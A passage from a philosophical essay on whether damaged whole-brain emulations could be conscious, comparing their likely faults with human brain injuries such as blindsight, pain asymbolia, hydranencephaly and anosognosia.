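A functionalist could accept Godfrey-Smith's point and model the metabolism as well. Seth would say that a model of metabolism isn't metabolism. But he allows that the special properties of living matter might turn out to be patterns of organisation at a finer scale, and a functionalist will ask why a computer couldn't have those patterns. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, objects that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property computers lack, or why it matters. One version of biological naturalism holds that computers can't achieve some crucial kind of functional sophistication. A flawless emulation would be good evidence against that version, but a damaged one wouldn't, since its failings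 might be the ones that version predicts.

Seth admits that his case isn't conclusive and may be entirely wrong. It seems strong enough to make us doubt that emulations have experiences, but not strong enough to make us confident that they have none.

### Why the hardware might matter

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a similar conclusion about ordinary computers, but for reasons unrelated to life. The theory measures a system's integrated information, Φ (phi), which is roughly how much its parts do together beyond what they would do separately. A system with more Φ than any system overlapping with it is a "complex", and according to the theory, complexes are what have experiences.

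The theory applies this measure to the physical machine. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch imagine a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They argue that the simulation would not be conscious, just as a simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. Each element of the computer's circuits connects to few others, so they suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes with very little integrated information. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that the computer would lack a unified causal structure whatever software it ran. On this theory, a damaged emulation's overactive pain system wouldn't make anyone suffer.

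According to the same paper, however, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as the parts of our brains do. The theory therefore rules out conscious emulations on today's kind of computer, but not on hardware with the physical structure of a brain.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that the theory implies functionalism about consciousness is false. Suppose operators moved an emulation from brain-like chips to an ordinary server, where it went through the same states in the same order. According to the theory, its experiences would vanish, yet it would still tell its family that it felt fine. Functionalists take this implication as evidence against the theory. The theory's defenders accept it because they think consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does. The emulation's reports can't settle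 the dispute, since they would be the same whichever side was right.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum raises a problem for emulations that copy only the brain's wiring, or connectome. The connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and other chemicals that change how neurons behave. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse and can switch whole circuits on or off. In people, drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or excitement, probably without altering the connectome.

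Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is what he calls the biological theory, on which experience requires the specific machinery of our neurons. The other is "subneural functionalism", on which experience still depends on functional roles, but on ones below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. He doesn't claim that the biological theory is true. Subneural functionalism would allow an emulation to be conscious, but its builders would need much more detail, possibly too much to be feasible.

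One of Block's arguments for the biological theory uses an experiment in which people briefly see 12 letters in three rows. They seem to see all 12 but can report only three or four. But they can report any one row if the experimenter names it just after the letters disappear. Block infers that we experience more than we can report, so being conscious can't just mean being available for report and reasoning, as one leading functionalist theory implies. Even if he is right, this is weak evidence against emulations being conscious, because it counts against that kind of functionalism but another kind might explain the extra letters.

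Functionalists can also reply that builders should include the missing chemistry, as many of the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected. That may answer Mandelbaum for some future emulation, but not for one built from wiring alone. Such an emulation may behave like a patient with severe apathy, but it isn't her counterpart, because it lacks neuromodulators altogether and no living patient does.

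Mandelbaum also suggests that desires and motives seem to involve feeling a certain way. If they do, the articulate emulation that asks its operators not to delete it may not want anything, in which case it would have no autonomy to respect. This is speculative, and it would be hard to keep believing about an emulation that made plans and carried them out.

### A different starting probability

Even someone undecided about all these theories can accept that the patient has been conscious, while no emulation is known to have been. A simple calculation shows what difference this makes.

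Let r be the probability that a system with this much damage still has the functions that experience requires. Let s be the probability that an emulation of this kind can have experiences at all. If the two are independent, then

P(patient is conscious) = r

P(emulation is conscious) = s × r

If, for illustration, r is 0.2 for both and s is 0.3, the patient has a 20 per cent chance of being conscious and the emulation has a 6 per cent chance.

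Testing for the functions doesn't close the gap. If a test is ten times as likely to give a positive result when the functions survive as when they don't, a positive result raises r from 20 to about 71 per cent, so the patient is probably conscious. It raises r for the emulation too, but leaves s unchanged, because a copied circuit would produce the same result whether or not it felt anything. The emulation's chance of being conscious is therefore 0.3 × 0.71, or about 21 per cent, and more positive results could never raise it above 30 per cent.

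Only a better theory of consciousness or a different kind of evidence could raise that ceiling. Seth notes that we have no reliable tests for consciousness outside the cases people already agree on, which are humans and perhaps some other animals. It isn't clear how anyone would calibrate a test for emulations.

Patients differ from emulations in more than their history. Some babies are born with such severe brain damage that nobody has ever known them to be conscious, yet doctors don't question whether human beings are the kind of thing that can be conscious. If an emulation worked well for two years before it deteriorated, that history is a reason to think its functions may still be there, but not that they ever came with experience.

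Even 6 per cent is enough to justify the cheap precautions that Sandberg's presumption supports, such as switching off a pain signal.

### Minds with backups

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) suggests a difference between patients and emulations that doesn't depend on whether emulations are conscious, a question he thinks probably has no answer. He objects to irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, and thinks it is worse when they are harder to replace. He considers deleting an emulation that has other copies "at worst like property damage", but thinks deleting the last copy should count as murder because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experience.

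Aaronson explores, but is sceptical of, the conjecture that quantum physics prevents anyone from perfectly copying a living brain. If the conjecture is true, every patient is irreplaceable, whereas an emulation is irreplaceable only if it has no backup.

The argument about backups applies only to deletion, since restoring a backup doesn't undo an hour of pain. It is also about what society loses, which may differ from what the emulation loses. If operators delete a contented emulation and never restore its backup, the backup does the emulation no good.

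Aaronson's account is less convincing when the emulation is damaged. An emulation that remembers almost nothing, made from a scan that is still on file, contains hardly anything unique, so his reasoning would give it very little protection. But a woman with advanced dementia has also lost most of what she knew, and killing her would still be murder, so her protection doesn't depend mainly on the value of her knowledge. Aaronson is right that copying makes some deletions reversible, unlike a patient's death. This changes what deletion does to an emulation, but it doesn't show that the emulation matters less.

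### Which objections defeat the analogy

Only the biological objections could defeat the analogy outright. If consciousness requires life, or if integrated information theory is true and the emulation runs on an ordinary computer, then the emulation feels nothing, however closely it matches a patient, and could matter only for some reason other than experience. But nobody knows whether either theory is true, so for now they only lower s, which weakens the analogy. Mandelbaum's objection rules out only comparisons between patients and emulations that leave out the brain's chemistry.

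If Kittay's view is correct, we can't use the analogy to argue that an emulation has a patient's full moral status just because it has the patient's capacities. We could still argue that it has a claim to pain relief, because that claim doesn't depend on belonging to a human community. The son could reasonably insist that the laboratory treat any signs of pain in his mother's emulation. But if he wanted the laboratory to keep the emulation running for the next 30 years, he would need a better argument than that a hospital would have kept his mother alive that long.

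## Whether errors in an emulation resemble brain injury

Comparing emulations with patients is most useful if emulations go wrong in roughly the same ways as brains. Strokes, tumours and degenerative diseases damage living tissue, and doctors have long experience with the effects. An emulation's faults would come from scanning errors, wrong guesses about how cells behave, and details deliberately left out to save money. A neurologist might recognise the effects of some of these faults, but others could produce conditions that no patient has ever had.

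### Missing synapses

Software maps a brain's wiring by tracing each neuron through images of the tissue and marking where it connects with others, but it makes mistakes. In a map of a fruit fly larva's brain, manual checking suggested that some connections were missing. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that if synapses store memories, as many neuroscientists think, missing synapses could erase or distort those memories. They compare the result to retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. More computing time would improve the map, but with diminishing returns, so somebody would have to decide how much to use to preserve a person's memories.

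Errors in an emulation would only partly resemble amnesia. Patients with retrograde amnesia typically lose recent memories more than old ones, and they usually keep their language and skills. There is no obvious reason why errors scattered through the whole wiring diagram would affect recent memories most, and they would also damage the circuits for speech and movement. Alzheimer's disease may be a closer match, since patients lose synapses, and pathologists have found that this loss correlates with cognitive decline better than the amount of plaque in the brain does. But Alzheimer's disease usually begins in particular regions and spreads, destroying cells as well as synapses.

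The pattern of errors in a scan would depend on the equipment. Technicians cut the brain into very thin slices, and if they lost several neighbouring ones, the emulation would have a flat gap through every structure in that plane. Damage from a stroke follows the blood vessels, and damage from a head injury depends on how the brain moved inside the skull, so neither produces a gap of that shape.

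The software can also add connections that the brain never had. Injured brains sometimes grow abnormal connections as they heal, but they don't gain many random ones all at once. An emulation with false connections might remember things that never happened. These false memories could be harder to notice than amnesia, because the emulation would answer questions about its past without hesitating.

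### Wrong settings in every cell

A wiring diagram doesn't show how easily each neuron fires or how strongly each synapse acts. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine these properties. Recordings of brain activity help, but more than one set of values for these properties often fits the same recordings. Builders could therefore copy the wiring correctly and still get every cell slightly wrong.

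An error in the settings of every modelled neuron most resembles a condition that disturbs the chemistry of the whole brain, such as intoxication, anaesthesia or very low blood sodium. If all the neurons fired too easily, the emulation might have something like a seizure. If they fired too rarely, it might resemble a sedated patient. The comparison doesn't extend to recovery. A drunk man's brain worked before he started drinking and will work again once he is sober, but the emulation may never have had the right settings, and its builders may not know what they are.

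Some errors come from the simulation software and have no biological cause. A computer advances an emulation in small time steps. Linssen and Koene explain that if the steps are too long, neurons can start firing together artificially. Shortening the steps gradually removes the problem, but halving them typically doubles the amount of computation. A recording of an emulation with this fault might look like a seizure, because neurons also fire together abnormally in many seizures. Its operators could end the apparent seizure by shortening the steps. Sandberg suggested that seizure-like activity might be evidence about whether an emulation is conscious, but operators should check the step length before treating it as such.

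Small errors may also add up. Linssen and Koene compare this to genetics, where studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. An emulation's builders might make dozens of simplifications that each seem harmless but together leave the copy a little more forgetful than the original and a little slower at everything. This would be a real loss to the person who paid for the scan, but a doctor might find nothing wrong with a patient who had the same abilities.

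### Missing chemistry and a missing body

Current models mostly leave out neuromodulators. An emulation with none would lack much of the chemistry that maintains wakefulness, so it might be more like a patient in a coma than one with Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's patients lose cells that produce the neuromodulator dopamine over years, and they move slowly and often lose motivation, but they keep much of the chemistry that maintains wakefulness.

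Builders might instead fix every neuromodulator at a typical level. The emulation would then stay in one state, perhaps that of a person halfway through an ordinary morning, and never become sleepy, excited or afraid. No patient lives like this. It might not be a bad way to exist, depending on the levels chosen. If the levels came from measurements of a stressed brain, the emulation might be permanently stressed, assuming it felt anything.

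An emulation without a simulated body would lack bodily input, and the closest human case might be a patient with a broken neck who feels nothing below the injury. But she still receives signals from her heart, lungs and gut through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, and hormones still reach her brain in the blood. The emulation would receive neither these signals nor the hormones. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connecting brain models to interactive bodies is not yet standard practice.

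Many people who lose a limb go on feeling pain in it. An emulation without a body might likewise feel pain in the body it lacks, or feel breathless because its breathing circuits got no response from any lungs. Seth's theory suggests instead that an emulation would have no emotions at all without a living body to regulate. Since nobody knows which is right, it would be sensible to supply signals from a simulated body at rest. This might take fairly little computing power compared with emulating the brain.

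Some omissions may be improvements rather than impairments. Linssen and Koene mention the brain's limited supply of oxygenated blood as a feature that builders may not want to copy. An emulation without blood vessels can't have a stroke.

### Why one score can't rank emulations

A single fidelity score would be convenient for regulators and customers. A simple example shows why it would mislead them. The numbers are invented.

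Suppose that two emulations of the same healthy woman each lack 1 per cent of her synapses. Emulation A lacks synapses at random. Emulation B lacks both hippocampi, which are small structures deep in the brain that help to form memories. We assume that they contained 1 per cent of her synapses. If a typical neuron has 10,000 synapses, nearly every neuron in A is missing between 70 and 130 of them. B has no hippocampal neurons, but most of its other neurons have all their synapses.

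Both emulations have 99 per cent of the original's synapses. But B, like patients who have lost both hippocampi, would form almost no new lasting memories of events. Nobody knows whether A would seem normal or a little forgetful, or whether its small errors would compound and make it work very badly.

We could measure performance instead of counting synapses, but the score would then depend on the choice of tests. Suppose that A scores 95 out of 100 on every test, while B scores 5 on tests of new learning and 100 on everything else. If w is the share of the tests that measure new learning, their average scores are

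A = 95

B = 100(1 − w) + 5w = 100 − 95w

The same two emulations can rank in either order, depending on what share of the tests measure new learning. If 4 per cent do, B averages 96.2 and ranks above A, but if 10 per cent do, B averages 90.5 and ranks below A.

Linssen and Koene favour comparing a profile of test results, covering both network activity and abilities such as planning, language and recalling personal memories. They accept that there is no agreement on which tests to use or what scores would be adequate. They also think even a comprehensive set of tests couldn't prove by itself that an emulation was faithful.

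Fidelity is only an emulation's likeness to the original person, so even a better fidelity score wouldn't measure moral status. Linssen and Koene note that if the original person was dyslexic, a faithful emulation should be dyslexic too. Curing the dyslexia would make the emulation less faithful, but it would hardly lower its moral status.

Ranking the moral status of emulations by neuron count could give very poor results. An emulation without a cerebellum would lack most of the original's neurons, yet it might be awake and talkative, since a few people have lived without one. An emulation that lacked only a small part of the brainstem would keep nearly all the neurons but might never wake up. If moral status depends on experience, the emulation with far fewer neurons probably has the stronger claim. Operators need to know which functions an emulation has, because theories of moral status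 disagree about which ones matter. For example, two emulations might have the same claim to pain relief even if one had a poor memory that affected the strength of its claim to be kept running.

### How damage spreads

The effects of a fault also depend on how the rest of the network responds to it. Achilli, Cautru and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recovery from disorders of consciousness*, using a network of 149 model neurons, nearly all of them arranged in four columns. The network had to remember a digit from 0 to 3 through a short delay and then indicate whether it was even. A score of 0.5 was chance level, and 1 was perfect.

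Once the network had learned the task, the researchers permanently silenced some of its neurons, either in one place, to imitate a stroke, or scattered, to imitate a traumatic brain injury. They then let the network go on learning for ten simulated seconds. With 7 per cent of the excitatory neurons (those that make others more likely to fire) silenced, the network scored 0.83 with concentrated damage and 0.94 with scattered damage. With 21 per cent silenced, the order reversed, and it scored 0.80 with concentrated damage and 0.71 with scattered damage.

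Achilli and colleagues think this happened because each column needed a minimum number of working neurons. A small concentrated injury disabled one column, while the same amount of scattered damage left all four working. A larger scattered injury could push all four below the minimum, while a concentrated one still spared some. In a larger network, concentrated damage remained worse for medium and large injuries, probably because the columns had more neurons to spare. A human brain has vastly more neurons, which is mildly encouraging for emulation A, but we can't infer its limit from results on 149 neurons.

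Different kinds of damage could also produce similar performance. Silencing 57 per cent of the excitatory neurons reduced the network's performance to chance, and so did silencing 57 per cent of both the excitatory neurons and the inhibitory ones, which restrain other neurons. But the measure of how closely the neurons fired together rose about six times as much when only excitatory neurons were silenced.

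This difference could affect treatment. Zolpidem, a sleeping pill that strengthens inhibition, improves the condition of an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of patients with disorders of consciousness. When Achilli and colleagues strengthened inhibition in their model, some networks that had lost many inhibitory neurons partly recovered, but networks with moderate or severe excitatory damage did not recover substantially. Two unresponsive emulations that behave alike might therefore need different repairs.

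Damaged brains also need time to adapt. A slow-growing tumour often causes less disability than a stroke affecting a similar amount of tissue, because the brain can reorganise as the tumour grows. An emulation's faults would all be present from the start, in a network that had developed with the parts it now lacked. In this respect it would be like a patient on the day of a stroke. If its builders left out plasticity, as the builders of the virtual fly largely did, the emulation would never recover.

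Plasticity might let the emulation recover from errors, but it could also make them worse. If the rules for changing synapses were slightly wrong, the emulation might work well in its first week and deteriorate over the following year. The nearest clinical condition is progressive dementia. Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and that its operator might then be liable. Unlike a doctor, the operator could start again from the original scan, but the new copy would not remember that year.

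### Computer models of injured brains

Researchers already make computer models of patients' whole brains. According to *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness*, these models reproduce signals such as EEG recordings or brain scans, either for a group of patients or for one person. *Brain network pathophysiology in dystonia* describes models of individual stroke patients in which the excitability of local brain areas predicted recovery of movement with physiotherapy, and models of epilepsy that can predict where seizures start.

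A computer model of the brain can reproduce a patient's brain activity without reproducing the injury. *Re-awakening the brain* (Dagnino, Escrichs and colleagues, 2024) modelled two groups of patients, 16 with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS) and 29 in a minimally conscious state. It divided the brain into 214 regions and represented each with one oscillator. The researchers took the initial connections between regions from an average of healthy people's scans, then adjusted them so that the model's activity fell into four recurring patterns about as often as the patients' activity did. They did not include any patient's lesion in the model. An emulation's activity could similarly match that of a patient with UWS but have a quite different cause.

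Alnagger, Cardone and colleagues (2025), in *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics to Treat Patients*, came closer to modelling individual patients. They used the brain wiring and activity of each of 46 patients and 35 healthy people to build 90-region models they call "digital twins". They disturbed one region at a time and measured how strongly and for how long the rest of the model responded. On average, models of patients with UWS responded less than models of minimally conscious patients or healthy people, but the latter two groups didn't differ significantly from each other. A larger study might find a difference, but this one suggests that a digital twin can miss much of what separates a woman who occasionally follows a mirror with her eyes from one who can hold a conversation.

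The researchers then simulated the effects of LSD and psilocybin in each patient's model. The response was related to the state of the wiring in patients with UWS, and to the existing pattern of activity in minimally conscious patients. *Personalized models of disorders of consciousness* points out that even patients with the same diagnosis differ greatly in their injuries, behaviour and abilities. Matching an emulation to a comparable patient therefore requires more than finding the diagnosis that fits it best.

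In *Adversarial AI reveals mechanisms and treatments for disorders of consciousness*, Toker, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to detect consciousness from more than 680,000 ten-second recordings of brain activity. They then developed simulations of conscious and comatose brains by setting them against these detectors. The simulations describe the average activity of large populations of neurons. They predicted that unconsciousness involves damage to a particular pathway through the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, and scans of 51 patients supported this. They also predicted that inhibitory cells in the cortex act more strongly on one another in coma, which was supported by tissue from six patients and a study of stroke in rats.

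These results suggest that a coarse model can capture some of the causes of unconsciousness, but not that the simulated "conscious" brain had any experiences. Its signals resembled those of conscious brains because the researchers had used the detectors to shape it, so a positive result from the same detectors isn't independent evidence of experience. This is close to Birch's gaming problem, although nobody intended to deceive. The builders of an emulation could easily make the same mistake by adjusting its settings until its EEG resembled that of an awake brain, then citing the EEG as evidence that it was conscious.

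The other models have similar limits. Achilli and colleagues caution that their network's score on the digit task shouldn't be confused with the scales doctors use to assess arousal and awareness. In *Neural field modeling and analysis of consciousness states in the brain*, Polyakov, Robinson and colleagues fitted a different kind of model to patients' EEG recordings, and they note that it was unclear how the model's parameters related to states of consciousness. Whole-brain models may help doctors choose treatments without settling how the models relate to consciousness, because the doctors already know there is a patient to treat.

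### Inheriting a tendency to mental illness

Even an emulation without errors might become ill. Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue for this in three steps:

1. Everything the mind does is done by the brain.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorder.
3. A whole-brain emulation does everything that the original brain does.

They conclude that the emulation will have the same propensity. They support the second premise with surveys, including one that found that 21 per cent of American adults had experienced mental illness in 2020. The third premise comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation and restricts the argument to successful copies of healthy brains. They leave out partial emulations. They also leave out copies of brains that are already ill, because they think such copies would obviously be ill too.

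The conclusion seems right for disorders that arise from the brain activity being copied. It is less certain for others, because a propensity to illness isn't quite a function, and its causes may lie partly outside the brain. Hormonal changes, infections, bereavement and poverty can contribute to mental illness. Krzanowski and Krzanowski accept the usual assumption that an emulation needn't reproduce the whole body, so an emulation might escape some of these causes, though it might also face new ones, such as learning that somebody had switched it off for ten years.

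Emulations with familiar disorders would closely resemble human patients but might be harder to treat. Many psychiatric drugs act on neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine. If the builders had left these chemicals out, a simulated antidepressant would have nothing to act on in a depressed emulation.

Linssen and Koene add that cheap emulations might develop mental disorders "not found in nature". They imagine companies offering emulation at different prices, with people who can't afford a good version living with mental or physical impairments. Suppose that one company saves money by lengthening the simulation's time step every evening, when its computers are busiest. Its customers might think clearly in the morning and become confused at night as their neurons started firing together. A psychiatrist might first suspect epilepsy, or the evening confusion that is common in dementia.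 The right treatment would be for the company to spend more on computing, which neither diagnosis would suggest. If the company knew the cause and refused, its customers would be more like patients whose hospital turns down the oxygen at night to save money than patients with an incurable disease.

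## What focal brain damage shows about lost function and surviving experience

Some emulations would lack one identifiable thing, such as a region that the scan missed, instead of having small errors everywhere. Neurologists have long studied similar losses in patients with focal brain damage. These studies are the best available evidence on whether losing a function means losing the experience associated with it, and so on whether an emulation without the regions linked to pain could still be in pain.

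In principle, a single patient who has an experience without a certain part of the brain can show that the part isn't necessary for that experience. But we have to be sure that the part is gone and that the experience is there, and most disputes about these patients are over one of these two points.

### Blindsight

People who lose the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain say they are blind in the opposite half of their visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments from the 1970s in which the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested one such patient, called DB. They asked him to guess where a light had flashed on his blind side. His guesses matched the light's position only weakly when he answered by moving his eyes, but very clearly when he reached out with a finger.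 He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance, even though he reported seeing nothing on that side.

Another patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts, but in some experiments he judged almost perfectly which way things were moving on his blind side. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight. Most researchers have taken it to show that people can use visual information deliberately without any visual experience.

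The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, disagrees. He thinks these patients have faint, abnormal visual experiences and are very reluctant to call them seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, which separates how strong a signal is from how strong it must be before a person reports it. Suppose that the strength of a sensation varies randomly around 0 when nothing is there and around d′ when something is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The patient says "I saw it" only when the strength exceeds a threshold c. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

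P(says "I saw it" when something is there) = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

If the patient must instead say in which of two intervals the object appeared, he can simply pick the interval with the stronger sensation, and his threshold is irrelevant:

P(picks the right interval) = Φ(d′/√2)

A patient with sensitivity d′ = 2 and a reporting criterion of c = 4 would report seeing the object about 2 per cent of the time but pick the right interval about 92 per cent of the time. So a patient with a single weak signal who is cautious about reporting it could appear to see without awareness.

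We can't tell from the equations whether the weak signal is conscious, so researchers have tried asking patients more carefully. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, first obtained the usual blindsight results from a patient called GR. A further experiment with a finer method of report suggested that she was having degraded visual experiences. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient who had completely lost her left primary visual cortex, and also found that the answer depended on how they measured awareness. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear when patients can rate their experience on a scale from none through weak to clear, though this doesn't rule out blindsight.

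Michel and Lau reply to Phillips in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's performance would suggest. They also point out that a change in someone's threshold may be partly a change in perception. They think blindsight is still important even if patients' awareness is reduced rather than absent, because it no longer matches their performance.

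Phillips seems to have shown that a patient's saying "I don't see it" is weak evidence that the patient has no visual experience, but not that experience always accompanies good performance. Suppose an emulation lacks a primary visual cortex and says it is blind, but steers its simulated body around the furniture. If Phillips is right, it may have visual experiences that it doesn't acknowledge, assuming emulations can have experiences at all. If the usual view is right, a human brain can perform a sophisticated function without the experience that normally goes with it. Matching an emulation to a patient function by function would then be less reliable than it looks, because we would need to know which functions come with experience.

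### Pain

In 1928, Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body but didn't find painful stimuli unpleasant. This condition is called pain asymbolia, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. Six of them come from a 1988 study by Berthier and colleagues, whose patients could feel and recognize pain but reacted to it remarkably little. The damage often includes part of the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, and neighbouring areas that process touch. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that this damage cuts the connection between these areas and the amygdala, which helps give sensations their emotional significance.

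Pain asymbolia supports the idea that the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness depend partly on different brain systems. An emulation missing the relevant connection might therefore report pain without minding it. This would greatly affect what its operators owed it, especially if only good and bad experiences matter morally.

But it would be risky to conclude that an emulation can't suffer just because it lacks the regions linked to suffering. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who was still emotionally aware of pain despite extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain. This is surprising given Geschwind's explanation. It also weakens Farah's inference that vegetative patients with an inactive anterior cingulate weren't suffering,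 because people may be able to suffer even with most of that region destroyed. However, the damage was not necessarily total, so the remaining tissue may have been enough to produce the patient's awareness of pain.

Surgeons treated the amnesic patient H.M.'s epilepsy by removing the amygdala and neighbouring parts of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* reports that afterwards, unlike people in control groups, he didn't find even the strongest heat stimulus painful, and that this was probably due to the loss of the amygdala. But Feinstein's patient also had extensive amygdala damage and still suffered. The two patients may have differed in what tissue remained, what else they had lost or how their brains had adapted, and two cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences matters.

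These cases suggest that if programmers leave out pain signals, as Sandberg proposed, it matters where they do so. Deleting the model of the anterior cingulate could leave an emulation that still suffered, and the operators might wrongly believe they had relieved its pain. Blocking pain signals before they reach the brain model looks safer, although it wouldn't stop pain that arises within the model.

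### The self and memory

The insula has also been proposed as the basis of the feeling of being a self. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reproduces an interview, reported by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, with a patient who had lost the whole insula on both sides to a brain infection. The patient said he had a sense of self. Asked what he would say if told that he wasn't there, he replied, "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf." Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, describe self-awareness that survived damage to the anterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex as well. So an emulation with a large gap in these regions might still have the self-consciousness that Levy and Savulescu require for a right to life.

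Dense amnesia is a less disputed example. People who can't form lasting memories of events still laugh at jokes and get bored or upset. H.M. was insensitive to heat, but his surgeons had removed the amygdala as well as part of the hippocampus, so his case isn't evidence that pain requires memory. Surgeons would still give an amnesic patient an anaesthetic, even though she would soon forget the operation.

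The operators of an amnesic emulation would have to treat it with the same care. If a daily test hurt, each morning the emulation would not remember that the test had always ended after a minute, so reassurance from the day before would not help. The operators would have to ask about the pain during the test, because the emulation would not remember it at the end of the week.

### Children born without most of their cortex

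Hydranencephaly is a rare condition in which a sac of fluid replaces all or almost all of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. According to *Hydranencephaly*, the condition usually spares the midbrain, the cerebellum and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. If these children are conscious, a human being can have experiences with very little cortex.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker thinks these children are conscious. In a passage that *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes, he describes joining an internet group for their carers, where he read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 with useful observations. He also spent a week at Disney World with five families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video. He found the children awake and responsive to their surroundings. This agreed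 with an earlier report by the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who examined four children with the condition and judged all four conscious.

Shewmon's observations warrant caution. He saw only four children, and families who join a support group and travel to a theme park may have children who are doing unusually well. Parents who know a child well can notice responses that a doctor would miss in a short appointment, but they may also see meaning in a reflex. The diagnosis is often mistaken, and parts of the frontal, temporal or occipital lobes may survive, so some of the children may have had more cortex than the name of their condition suggests.

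Another difficulty is that the judgement rests on behaviour. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes many clinicians' working assumption that a response requiring cognitive processing indicates consciousness. But anyone who thinks blindsight is unconscious already believes that some quite complex responses involve no experience, so they would need another reason to treat the children's responses differently. One possible reason is that the children respond to people and events spontaneously, whereas blindsight patients usually have to be told to guess.

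It seems reasonable to treat these children as conscious, as their families do, even though the evidence falls short of proof. An emulation with a working brainstem and thalamus but no cortex deserves some of the same caution. The case for its being conscious would be weaker, because the children's brains developed without most of the cortex, while the emulation would copy the brainstem of an adult who had relied on a cortex for decades.

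### Patients who are wrong about themselves

Neurology gives us reason to doubt what an emulation would tell us about its own losses, even if it is sincere. Patients with anosognosia are unaware of their own impairment. In Anton syndrome, its most extreme visual form, they are completely blind and don't know it. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied that she couldn't see. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could state his name, the hospital and the month five days after admission. He said that he could see, but when doctors showed him a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. Ferreira and colleagues couldn't rule out that delirium contributed to this.

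Milder forms of anosognosia are common. *When visual metacognition fails*, by Michel, Gao and colleagues, collects studies of people who had lost half their visual field. The share who were unaware of the loss ranged from 19 to 88 per cent across the studies. One man who had lost all colour vision was astonished when doctors demonstrated this to him, and blamed the lighting. When they asked whether he had found it difficult to eat colourless food, he said no, because one simply knows what colour one's food is.

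Michel and colleagues think noticing a visual loss takes three steps. A person must have an expectation of what normal vision would provide, compare it with the visual input they are getting, and judge that the two don't match. If any of these steps fails, the person keeps believing nothing is wrong. In several cases, patients did not realise they had been blind until some of their sight came back.

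An emulation could fail at the same steps. Suppose its builders never connected its visual system. It remembers a lifetime of seeing, and if it receives no signal that vision has failed, it may say that it sees perfectly well or that somebody has turned out the lights. If the builders then partially repair the visual system, the emulation may start to complain. The operators might think they had made it worse, when the emulation had only become able to notice the problem.

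Complaints and reassurances therefore deserve different weight. Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance that an emulation has lost half its visual field. Michel and colleagues cite one study in which 55 per cent of patients with this loss were unaware of it. If emulations are similar, and an emulation with normal vision says it sees normally 98 per cent of the time, then

P(normal vision, given "I see normally") = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.55) ≈ 64%

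P(lost vision, given a complaint) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.02) ≈ 96%

An emulation's complaint that something is wrong makes a fault almost certain, while its reassurance that nothing is wrong barely changes the odds. This assumes that emulations rarely complain when nothing is wrong, and nobody knows how often they do. Operators could measure how well emulations notice faults by switching off a known part of the visual system for a minute, with the emulations' permission, and asking whether anything had changed.

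Pain differs from vision in that a man who feels pain in an amputated leg is right that he is in pain, though he is wrong about having the leg. So if an emulation says that its foot hurts, showing that it has no foot doesn't show that it isn't in pain.

None of these patients was wrong about whether they were conscious. A blind man who claims to see presumably has other experiences, so Anton syndrome doesn't show that something with no experiences could sincerely claim to have them. But it does undermine the idea that an emulation couldn't be wrong about whether it has experiences, because failing to notice one's own blindness would once have seemed just as impossible.

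### Islands of awareness

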